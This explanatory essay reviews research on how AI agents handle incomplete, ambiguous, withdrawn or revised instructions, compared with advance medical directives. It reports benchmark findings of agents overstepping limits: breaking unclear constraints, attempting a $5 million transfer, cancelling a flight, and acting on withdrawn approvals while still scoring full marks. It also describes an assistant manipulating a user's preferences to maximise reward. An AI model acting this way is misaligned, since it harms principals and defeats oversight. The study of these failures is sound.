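Good judgment here means working out what the principal wants. OpenAI writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is its own goal, and that it does not want its models to pursue this goal autonomously. In an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) told models to handle unclear cases by working out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and asking questions as appropriate.

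Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), the corresponding document for the company's Claude models, generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules. Anthropic wants Claude to find the best action in situations that a rule failed to anticipate. The company acknowledges that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, but it says rules can also do harm "in circumstances where they don't actually serve their goal".

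Both companies therefore depend on the model to detect when an instruction doesn't fit the situation. It could learn this from examples, but Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases. OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to do things nobody had authorised, ABC News reported in October 2026.

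### Gaps in the instruction

Few people who instruct an agent write down everything it needs to know. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents deal with the gaps. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a shared folder. One version was complete. The other six left out or blurred the goal, the context (such as which files to use) or the constraints (what the agent must not do). The researchers tested five models, from the GPT-5.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.3 families, in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and context. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

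| Instruction | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77% | 99% | 77% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 26% | 94% | 25% | 13% |
| Goal missing | 14% | 93% | 13% | 32% |
| Context ambiguous | 30% | 92% | 28% | 12% |
| Context missing | 21% | 92% | 19% | 16% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72% | 47% | 34% | 6% |
| Constraint missing | 78% | 5% | 0% | 5% |

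When a constraint is unclear, the agent finishes the task about as often as usual, so its principal may not notice a problem. An unclear goal is easier to notice because the agent usually fails to finish. Agents also asked for clarification least often when a constraint was unclear.

The researchers scored the agents in the last row against a rule that nobody had given them, so the zero there looks worse than it is. The row above is a fairer test, because those agents could see that a restriction existed but not how far it extended. In one scheduling task, the instructions prohibited using clearly secret material but described the profile-reading tools as resources for the job. A careful assistant would ask whether the profiles were off limits. Across all tasks with an ambiguous constraint, agents asked a question in about one run in seventeen and broke the intended constraint in more than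 half.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so the researchers estimated the effect of answers by assuming that an agent that asked would then do as well as it did with complete instructions. With a missing goal, success would rise from 12.5 to 36.6 percent. With a missing constraint, it would rise from zero to only 3.2 percent, because agents asked in just 4.9 percent of runs and would have succeeded in about 65 percent of those (0.049 × 0.65 ≈ 0.032).

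This reluctance to ask varies with the harness, the software around the model. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents asked in 27 percent of runs in the NullClaw harness and in 9 to 11 percent in the other three. DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone asked in 47 percent of runs in NullClaw and 3 percent in OpenClaw. Someone who writes a standing instruction may know which model will carry it out, but probably doesn't know how the harness will affect the model's readiness to ask.

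In the experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best average with incomplete instructions, but its results were inconsistent. It succeeded at least once in three attempts in 40 percent of cases, but all three times in only 11 percent. A user who schedules a weekly task and finds the first Friday's email correct therefore can't assume that later ones will be.

Developers can train a model to ask useful questions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to interrupt an agent with a question, and rewarded it when the answer made the user's true goal more probable. Agents' success rate rose by 3.7 percent, with an average of only 0.3 extra steps. Asking more questions did not help by itself. In one comparison, agents succeeded 15.4 percent of the time without the small model, 14.9 percent with an untrained version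 that stepped in 4.2 times per task, and 17.8 percent with the trained version, which stepped in 1.3 times. The study shows that training can improve questions, but the gains were small and the users were simulated.

### When the agent should hold back

Sometimes an agent should not carry out an instruction until someone has clarified it. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents recognise such cases, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should carry out one but refuse or ask a question in the other, for instance because two of the requirements contradict each other. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25 percent.

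None of the 17 models reached 60 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4, while the average was 45.7. On average, models acted correctly in 81 percent of the tasks they should have carried out, but held back in only 59 percent of the tasks they should not have carried out. The scores depended heavily on the reason for holding back.

| Reason to hold back | Average of the 17 models | Best model |
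|---|---|---|
| Sources disagree about a fact | 28% | 40% |
| Requirements contradict each other | 33% | 69% |
| The stakes are high | 36% | 53% |
| The instruction is ambiguous | 39% | 53% |
| A risk emerges during the work | 55% | 74% |

Agents were no more careful when a mistake would be hard to undo. In the tasks where they should have held back, models refused 63 percent of the time if the task would change something, such as deleting a file, and 62 percent if it only called for a report. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account did not hold enough money.

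Many failures happened because the agent acted too early. In one task, seven models cancelled a user's flight before identifying a contradiction in the rebooking instructions, which left the user with no flight. Reading all the instructions before taking the first irreversible step would have prevented this. Other failures are harder to explain, because the agent had received a warning sign and went ahead anyway. This happened in 74 percent of failures on tasks where the reason to stop appeared only during the work, with the warning sign coming from a tool.

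The companies have since released more capable models, which may score higher. In this study, though, more capable models were not reliably better at holding back. Newer Claude and Gemini models improved on their predecessors in this respect, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at completing tasks but worse at holding back.

### A permission that lapses before the agent acts

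An instruction can be clear and complete when an agent reads it but out of date when the agent acts on it. Suppose a manager approves a software release and an agent prepares it. During the final tests, the manager withdraws the approval. The files have not changed, so the tests pass, and the agent publishes the release even though it no longer has permission.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, calls this temporal authority divergence. It occurs when a justification that was valid at the time the agent planned an action is no longer valid when the agent carries it out. In symbols, there is a justification *J* for which

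Valid(*x*₁, *J*) ∧ ¬Valid(*x*₂, *J*)

Here *x*₁ stands for the state of the world and the intended action at the time of planning, and *x*₂ for the same two things at the moment of acting. ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". A justification includes the approval, the facts it depended on and the exact action it covered. It can therefore fail if the manager withdraws the approval, one of those facts changes, or the agent does something slightly different from what it planned. The action may still be permitted if another valid approval covers it.

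Santos-Grueiro tested how agents cope when permissions change partway through a task, using 18 tasks. The agents' instructions allowed them to make a change only while the owner's approval, and the conditions under which the owner had given it, still held. After an agent started, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. Some agents were not told, some received a notice, and some had a tool to check. The table shows in how many of 36 runs the agent completed the task without permission.

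| Model | Heard nothing | Received a notice | Could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

(Fable has fewer runs because Anthropic's system refused some of the requests under its cybersecurity rules.)

Some of the failures in the "heard nothing" column were unavoidable, since an agent cannot respect a withdrawal it has no way of discovering. But in 14 of the 36 runs, the agents could have discovered the change with their ordinary tools. Each of the five models still went ahead in more than half of these runs (for Fable, more than half of those that Anthropic's system allowed).

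A notice of the change was enough for GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models to follow the rule. The checking tool helped only if the model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet 5.5 in 12. This evidence suggests that a principal who changes an instruction should tell the agent directly rather than expect it to check.

Ordinary tests can fail to detect when an agent acts on permission that has been withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro added a late withdrawal of permission to three customer-service tasks from an established test. Four of the models made the forbidden change every time but still received full marks, because the official scoring compared only the final contents of the database.

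### Remembering why a permission exists

An agent may know exactly what it is allowed to do today and still be unable to work out what will change if someone's authority is withdrawn. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has scheduled a data export with its manager's permission. The company had given the manager the right to grant that permission, but then withdraws it. The export may still go ahead if the company had also authorised the agent directly, but not if the agent's permission came only through the manager. Before the withdrawal, a list of who may do what would look identical in both cases.

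The number of such hidden differences grows very quickly as people or agents are added. With ten below the owner, at least 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) sets of grants can produce the same permissions now but different permissions after some later series of changes. But 45 yes-or-no entries are enough to tell these sets apart, so a system needs little storage for the necessary record if its designer knows what to record.

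Choi and colleagues tested models on pairs of histories that had the same current permissions but required opposite answers after the same withdrawal. GPT-5.6 answered both halves correctly in 30 of 32 pairs when it had the full history, but in none when it had a short summary instead. The two histories in each pair had produced the same summary, so better reasoning could not have helped. Agents that run for a long time often have to work from condensed notes, and they cannot recover a distinction that their notes leave out.

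The researchers then let two smaller models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, keep their own notes, which each model updated after every eight events.

| What the model had when it answered | Qwen3.6, correct pairs of 96 | Gemma 4, correct pairs of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact record of permissions | 94 | 88 |
| Full history | 90 | 86 |
| Its own notes | 57 | 61 |

The models lost information even though the space for notes was always large enough for an exact record. A model could also answer wrongly when its notes were adequate. When permissions had expiry dates, Gemma 4's notes contained what it needed for the researchers' test questions in 30 of 32 pairs, but it answered only 15 of those 30 correctly. These were small models working on artificial histories, so the exact rates matter less than the finding that an agent can fail to keep a record of its permissions, or keep one and still fail to use it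 correctly.

### Revising one part of an instruction

People more often revise an instruction than withdraw it. Suppose a user asks an agent to book flights for two passengers, with a limit of $100 per ticket, and then changes the travel date of one passenger, B. The agent could keep using the old approval, which no longer fits. It could treat everything as cancelled and ask the user to approve both bookings again. Or it could work out which parts of the approval depended on B's date.

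The system in *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the last approach. It keeps a map of what the user has approved, what the agent has learned (such as the current fare), and which items depend on which. When the user changes B's date, B's chosen flight lapses but the other passenger's booking stands. If B's new flight costs $120, the system asks the user only whether to raise B's limit. It asks separately about consequences the user may not have noticed. For example, a user who agrees to pay a $348 fare with a $500 non-refundable certificate has not necessarily agreed to lose the remaining $152.

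Wang and colleagues tested the system with three models on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, using simulated customers. The number of runs that included an unsafe action fell from 75 to 8 out of 492. On the airline tasks, the share that agents completed without any unsafe action rose from 60 to 80 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 50 to 64 percent for GPT-5.6-Terra and from 50 to 72 percent for Gemini-3.6-Flash, so the drop in unsafe runs didn't come from refusing more work. The changes on the retail tasks were smaller, and DeepSeek's rate fell slightly, from 86.8 to 85.1 percent.

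On the airline tasks, the researchers made the system cancel every approval after any change and ask for everything that was missing. With this method, 18 of 150 runs included an unsafe action, compared with 6 when the system cancelled only the affected part.

Repeated requests also use up the user's patience. In a separate test that used fixed rules instead of a live model, Wang and colleagues limited the system to four answers from the user. Asking for every approval again led to a safe result in 25 percent of cases. Reusing old approvals was also safe in 25 percent, although it completed 87.5 percent of the tasks. Updating only the affected part was safe in 92 percent. The researchers designed this test to exercise their own method, so it is weaker evidence than the airline and retail tasks.

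The method relies on developers to specify correctly which approvals depend on which facts. If a developer forgets to record that a hotel booking depends on the flight date, the agent will keep the booking after the user changes that date.

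## What the medical experience suggests for standing instructions to AI agents

A developer who forgets that a hotel booking depends on a flight date makes much the same mistake as the woman who signed a form about terminal illness and then caught pneumonia. Each planned for one situation and left someone else to act in another. The table compares the two cases step by step. In the last column, "experiment" means researchers have observed the problem in AI agents, and "analogy" means the parallel is only an inference from medicine.

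| Step | What went wrong in medicine | Counterpart for an AI agent | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming the wish | People predicted badly what they would want when ill | A principal approves a rule and later dislikes its results | Analogy |
| Wording | General forms were vague, and detailed ones left out situations | Agents broke a loosely worded limit in over half of Huang and colleagues' runs | Experiment |
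| Delivery | Forms stayed in drawers, or in charts that doctors had not read | Agents acted on approvals that the owner had withdrawn | Experiment |
| Trigger | Doctors disagreed about whether a directive's condition had occurred | Agents missed reasons to stop in Liu and colleagues' tests | Experiment |
| Gaps | Relatives and doctors often relied on their own views | Agents usually guessed instead of asking | Experiment |
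| Later objection | Doctors had to weigh a patient's present words against her earlier ones | A user tells an agent to ignore a limit he once asked it to enforce | Analogy |
| Revision | Few people updated their forms | A principal leaves an outdated instruction running | Analogy |

The experiments used artificial tasks, and none followed real principals for years to see whether they regretted their instructions. Similar failures by agents and medical staff can also have different causes. Ambulance staff misread living wills partly because they believed that having one meant "do not resuscitate", and adding a single line corrected some of these misreadings. An agent that ignores a limit has no such belief to correct, so the same remedy may not help.

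### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference is that an agent can often ask its principal what to do. The woman with pneumonia was unconscious, but a purchasing manager can usually answer a question. Most of the trouble with living wills comes from having to predict an answer that nobody can check, and an agent doesn't have to do that when its principal can reply in five minutes.

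An agent can also read all its instructions each time it acts, whereas most doctors in SUPPORT did not know about their patient's directive. Getting instructions to an agent should therefore be much easier than getting directives to doctors, provided that the agent works from the full instructions and not from a summary.

Most directives refuse treatment, while most instructions to AI agents authorise action. When a living will is unclear, doctors can usually treat first and stop later. AI agents have no such general default, because doing nothing is usually harmless when it leaves an email unsent but not when it lets an insurance policy lapse. Riedl and Desai (2025) explain in *AI Agents and the Law* that a human agent with incomplete instructions has implied legal authority to do what he "reasonably understands" the task to require when he acts. If his principal wants a document delivered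 overnight by 10 a.m. for at most $100, he may choose a $95 courier over the $75 post because the post has been unreliable. If he spends $150, he may have to pay the extra $50 himself.

A software agent cannot pay the $50, so it lacks one of the reasons a human agent has to be careful. It may also find it hard to tell what is reasonable. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent buying eggs just after an outbreak of bird flu. Its principal would normally want the best price, but might now prefer to pay far more or to go without.

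Finally, an agent may influence what its principal later wants. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a woman called Alice who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order some. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up content with a result that would have horrified her when she gave the first instruction.

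Carroll and colleagues consider a system that maximises the total score a person would give its behaviour, with each action scored according to the person's state of mind at the time. In one example, showing conspiracy theories to a man called Bob scores −100 the first time, because he dislikes them, and 100 each time after that, because he now believes them. Over ten rounds the total is 800, so the system does best by converting him. Developers could instead score everything by his original state of mind. That would protect Bob, but it would keep a man who already believed in conspiracy theories from ever giving them up.

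Dworkin and Dresser disagreed about whether Margo's earlier values or her present enjoyment should govern her care. Carroll and colleagues address much the same choice for AI systems by comparing eight ways of deciding which preferences count. Each either rewards influence that people would not want or makes the system so cautious that its best option in many settings is to do nothing. Their models are simple and do not show how often real assistants change people's minds. But they are a good reason for a principal to record what her agent told her before she changed an instruction, because the change is weaker evidence of what she wants if the agent talked her into it.

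### Absence, incapacity and incomprehension

An agent may be unable to consult its principal because she is absent, has lost capacity, or cannot understand the choice.

Absence is the easiest case. A manager on a night flight will be able to decide for herself when she lands in the morning, so the agent should try to keep the choice open until then.

Advance directives usually apply because a patient has lost capacity, and an AI agent could face the same situation if it has paid a man's bills for years and he develops dementia. Waiting for him to recover will not help. He may still answer the agent's questions fluently, but his answers, like PW's about the transfusion, may no longer be reliable. Someone else has to make the decisions, and he can name that person in advance, as a patient appoints a proxy.

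Incomprehension can be a problem even when the principal is awake, competent and happy to reply, because her "yes" means little if she does not understand the options. This already happens in a mild form when someone approves a change to code that she cannot read. Researchers expect a much more serious form if AI systems become far more capable than people.

Suppose a woman in 1850 wrote that nobody should disturb her once she stopped breathing. Read literally, her instruction refuses a ventilator, but she had no view about ventilators for a doctor to discover, because she had no concept of a machine that could breathe for her for two weeks until she was well enough to go home. The test in English law is whether an unforeseen circumstance would have changed the patient's decision, which assumes that she would still recognise the decision as hers. A proxy from 1850 could not help either, because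 he would not have known about ventilators.

Failing to understand a situation is more like the problem with her directive than like being absent or ordinarily incapacitated, because the person lacks the necessary concept. If she had been awake, doctors could have explained a ventilator to her in an afternoon, but nobody knows how far people could follow explanations from a system much more capable than they are.

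### Ants instructing humans

Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* explores this problem with humans as the more capable system. In its scenario, ants have somehow got humans to do what ants want, as ants understand it. Seven short fictional memoirs are narrated by humans living under different versions of this arrangement.

| What the humans do | What happens |
|---|---|
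| Only tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | The ants die of a disease, and the humans have no idea what to do |
| Whatever gives them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside ant colonies |
| Study the world, but keep to the old tasks | They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it |
| Give the ants information, without intervening | They can report where food is but cannot explain infection |
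| Take only actions that ants recognise | They lead infected ants away but may not make an antifungal |
| Anything, as long as the ants' way of life stays the same | They spread through the galaxy to protect ants, who can never leave Earth |
| What a council thinks the ants would want if they understood | They send some ants on journeys at close to the speed of light |

The council is attempting substituted judgment. Conitzer doubts that its question has an answer, because an ant that understood space travel would no longer be much like an ant. The council could instead maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but it would then be applying its own idea of what is good for them. Doctors do something similar when they act in the best interests of a patient whose wishes nobody knows. This is easier to accept in medicine because doctor and patient are both human and mostly agree about what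 makes a life go well. People cannot assume the same agreement with an AI system.

Conitzer concludes that none of the seven versions is completely satisfactory. He limits this conclusion to systems as far beyond people as people are beyond ants, and thinks many researchers have more modest systems in mind. People can also learn in ways that ants cannot. Conitzer suspects that some things will stay beyond human understanding, noting that quantum physics is still unintuitive after a century. But engineers use quantum physics every day without finding it intuitive, so people may be able to make sensible decisions about things they only partly understand.

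### Writing the rules first and correcting them later

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cycle of instruction and review for principals who can understand the choices. Its example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Approving each one would defeat the purpose of having an agent. But over a week, most of the meetings the agent declines might be with students who need supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice. She would object to this pattern even if she could defend each refusal.

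Baum and colleagues want her to set out four things before the agent starts: what it is for, what it may and may not do, which values it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. She then reviews what it did, revises her instructions and starts again. They do not expect her to foresee everything, because she may not realise how much she cares about supervising students until she sees the week's refusals.

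They identify four ways in which this can fail, and each has a close match in medicine.

| Type of failure | Meaning | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The principal's instructions are incomplete or unsuitable | Few directives in the SUPPORT files gave specific instructions on life-sustaining treatment |
| Translation | The system does not put the instructions into a form the agent can use | Most physicians in one survey misread living wills as DNR orders |
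| Compliance | The agent does not act on the instructions | Many patients whose POLST limited treatment received intensive care that potentially conflicted with it |
| Inspection | Nobody properly compares what happened with the instructions | Researchers reading charts cannot tell whether care matched the patient's goals |

Experience with advance directives suggests that it would be useful for this list to separate mistaken wishes from bad wording. Baum and colleagues treat a specification failure as the principal's failure to use an ability she has, though they would excuse her for a gap she could not reasonably have foreseen. But many patients who had thought hard about their directives were still wrong about what they would want, or had signed somebody else's wording. A principal can likewise state a mistaken wish clearly, in which case better drafting will not help her, but seeing the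 results might.

Failures of translation are also hard to tell apart from failures of compliance. When a patient with a comfort-only POLST ends up in intensive care, staff may have lost the form, misread it or ignored it, or she may have changed her mind. An agent's developer can narrow down the cause by recording which instructions were in the model's context when it acted.

The list also has no clear place for cases where people understand a condition but don't notice that it has been met. AB's doctors had his living will for months before anyone raised his unwanted tube feeding with the court. Similarly, an agent could have a clear instruction to stop if a supplier changes hands, but never check who owns the supplier.

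The greatest advantage of AI agents over living wills is that the principal can inspect what was done. Most patients never regain the capacity to judge what their doctors did, but P can do so after each manic episode, and the head of the research group can check her agent's work every Friday. She may not do it, though. People seldom revise their living wills, so it would be unwise to rely on principals to review their instructions unprompted.

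### When to ask

Let *p* be the chance that an instruction does not fit the situation, *L* the loss if the agent carries it out anyway, and *c* the cost of asking. An agent that goes ahead has an expected loss of *pL*. One that asks, and gets a correct answer in time, loses only *c*. It should therefore ask when

*pL* > *c*, or equivalently when *p* > *c*/*L*

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version. Before asking a question, the agent estimates how well it could do after each possible answer and averages these estimates, weighted by how likely each answer is. It then subtracts how well it expects to do if it takes its best action now, without asking. It asks only if the difference is greater than the burden on the user.

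Suppose a company tells its agent, "Renew our supplier contracts when they fall due." Each renewal the company would not have wanted costs it $20,000, while asking the purchasing manager first takes half an hour of the manager's time, or $50. (These figures are invented.) The agent should therefore ask whenever the chance that the company would not want a renewal is above 50/20,000, or 0.25 percent.

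In an ordinary year, the chance of a misfit is 0.1 percent per contract. The expected loss from renewing is then $20, less than the $50 it costs to ask, so the agent should renew without asking. Suppose a competitor then buys a supplier that makes parts from the company's confidential designs. If the chance of a misfit rises to 10 percent, the expected loss is $2,000, and the agent should ask.

Asking about all 200 contracts would cost $10,000 a year. If five suppliers change owners each year, asking only about their contracts would cost $250 and avoid $10,000 in expected losses. Most of the benefit therefore comes from knowing which five to ask about.

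The formula cannot help an agent that misjudges *p*. An agent that overlooks the sale will put the chance at 0.1 percent and renew. Tests of agents that estimate the value of their own questions have given mixed results. Dong and colleagues' method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. But in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) adapted the method for customer-service tasks and found that an agent using it took up slightly more of users' attention, and completed the tasks slightly less well, than one that could ask unlimited questions.

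A simple limit of one to three questions worked better there. It reduced the demand on attention by 36 to 73 percent and kept 86 to 94 percent of the agents' scores. A fixed limit is risky when mistakes are rare but expensive, because an agent that has used up its three questions on delivery times cannot ask about the supplier's new owner. Unlimited questions are risky too, because the manager's two-hundredth answer may be worth much less than her first. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes how people who review many requests can tire until they approve them by reflex.

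A company could check its agent's questions against decisions whose best outcome the company already knows. *From Questions to Decisions*, a 2026 benchmark, does this with planning problems, using a solver to calculate how much an agent would lose by deciding without each missing fact.

The agent also has to ask early enough. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) withheld part of an instruction and supplied it at different points during the work. In one set of tasks with an unclear goal, agents that never received the missing part succeeded at least once in three attempts in 40 percent of cases. This rose to 78 percent when they received it a tenth of the way through, but only to 44 percent when they received it halfway. Information about which data to use stayed helpful for longer. The samples were small and the models are now old, but it makes sense that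 late answers help less, because they cannot improve steps that the agent has already taken and cannot undo.

### When nobody can answer in time

Suppose the contract with the supplier that was sold ends at midnight and the agent can't reach the manager. The agent can renew for a year, let the contract lapse, or pay $600 extra to extend it for a month. If the company wanted to keep the supplier, a lapse would cost it $15,000. If the company didn't want to keep the supplier, a month's extension would do $1,500 of harm in addition to the $600.

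| Option | Cost if the company wants to renew (90%) | Cost if it does not (10%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew for a year | $0 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Let the contract lapse | $15,000 | $0 | $13,500 |
| Extend for a month | $600 | $2,100 | $750 |

The extension is the best choice, although it costs far more than a $50 question would have. The extension is better than renewal only when the chance of a misfit is above about 3.2 percent (600/18,500). If the chance is between 0.25 and 3.2 percent, the agent should ask when it can and renew when it cannot.

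An extension works like a time-limited trial of treatment and can fail in the same ways. Someone has to decide what to do when the month ends, or the agent may keep extending the contract, much as AB's tube feeding went on. The extension must also be reversible in the respect that matters to the company. If the new owner can copy the designs in a day, even a one-month extension gives away what the company wanted to protect.

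When a mistake is easy to undo, the agent may not need to ask first. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that compares the value of asking with the value of acting and letting the user correct it. For example, drafting a renewal letter for the manager to edit is probably better than asking her how to word it.

None of this works well when the principal cannot understand the choice. If her answer would reveal only a fraction *r* of the misfits, asking is worth at most *rpL*, which is close to zero when she understands almost nothing. A temporary step helps only if somebody will understand more by the time it ends. People could restrict such an agent to actions whose results they can judge, but they would give up many of its benefits, like the ants whose helpers could not make an antifungal.

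### Rewriting the instruction

The company's original instruction is a single sentence. A better version could read:

- **Purpose:** Keep parts arriving without interruption, from suppliers we trust with our designs.
- **Authority:** When a contract falls due, renew it for up to a year if the price has risen by no more than 5 percent. Otherwise, ask.
- **Trigger:** Before renewing, check whether the supplier has changed owner since we last signed. If it has, or if you cannot find out, ask before you renew.
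- **Person to ask:** Priya Shah, head of purchasing, or the finance director if she does not reply within three working days. If neither replies before the contract ends, extend it once, for a month at most, and tell them both.
- **Expiry:** 30 November 2027. After that, prepare renewals but sign nothing until Priya Shah confirms this instruction.
- **Countermands:** Stop at once if either of them tells you to. Accept wider powers only if both confirm them in writing.

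The limits are explicit because agents seldom ask about unclear ones. For the same reason, Huang and colleagues advise users to begin by stating what an agent may do and which data it may use. Each addition to the instructions also has a drawback.

| Part | Cost |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Almost nothing to write, but the agent gains discretion and becomes harder to predict |
| Trigger | $400 a year for 200 ownership checks at $2 each, and $250 for five questions; it misses any change that nobody listed |
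| Person to ask | Delay while the agent waits, and the cost of an extension if nobody replies |
| Expiry | $200 a year for a two-hour review; contracts may lapse if Shah forgets it |
| Countermands | A mistaken message can interrupt supplies, and useful new powers have to wait for a second person |

The regular costs come to about $850 a year, and expected losses fall by up to $10,000. If the ownership check found only half of the sales, expected losses would still fall by about $5,000. The expiry date needs the most care, because a date like the one on XB's form can end an instruction just when its author needs it. Here the agent keeps preparing renewals after the date, so a missed review causes a delay instead of a sudden gap.

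The rule on countermands makes it easier to stop the agent than to give it more power, because the company can usually correct an unnecessary stop. Some principals will instead want an agent that resists their later countermands. A man who gambles might ask an agent to block payments to betting sites even if he later begs it to let one through. He could let himself cancel the block with 48 hours' notice and have it expire after three months. A short delay is easier to justify than an absolute refusal because he may still have capacity when he objects, unlike P in a full manic episode.

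A countermand must also reach the people who deal with the agent. Blycha and colleagues point out that under common law, a principal who has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound to someone who deals with it in good faith, unaware that its authority has ended. In *Drew v Nunn*, an English case from 1879, a man's insanity had ended his agent's authority, but he was still liable to a trader who had not heard about it. If Shah withdraws the agent's authority at noon and the message reaches it an hour late, a supplier may be able to hold the company to a renewal the agent signed in between.
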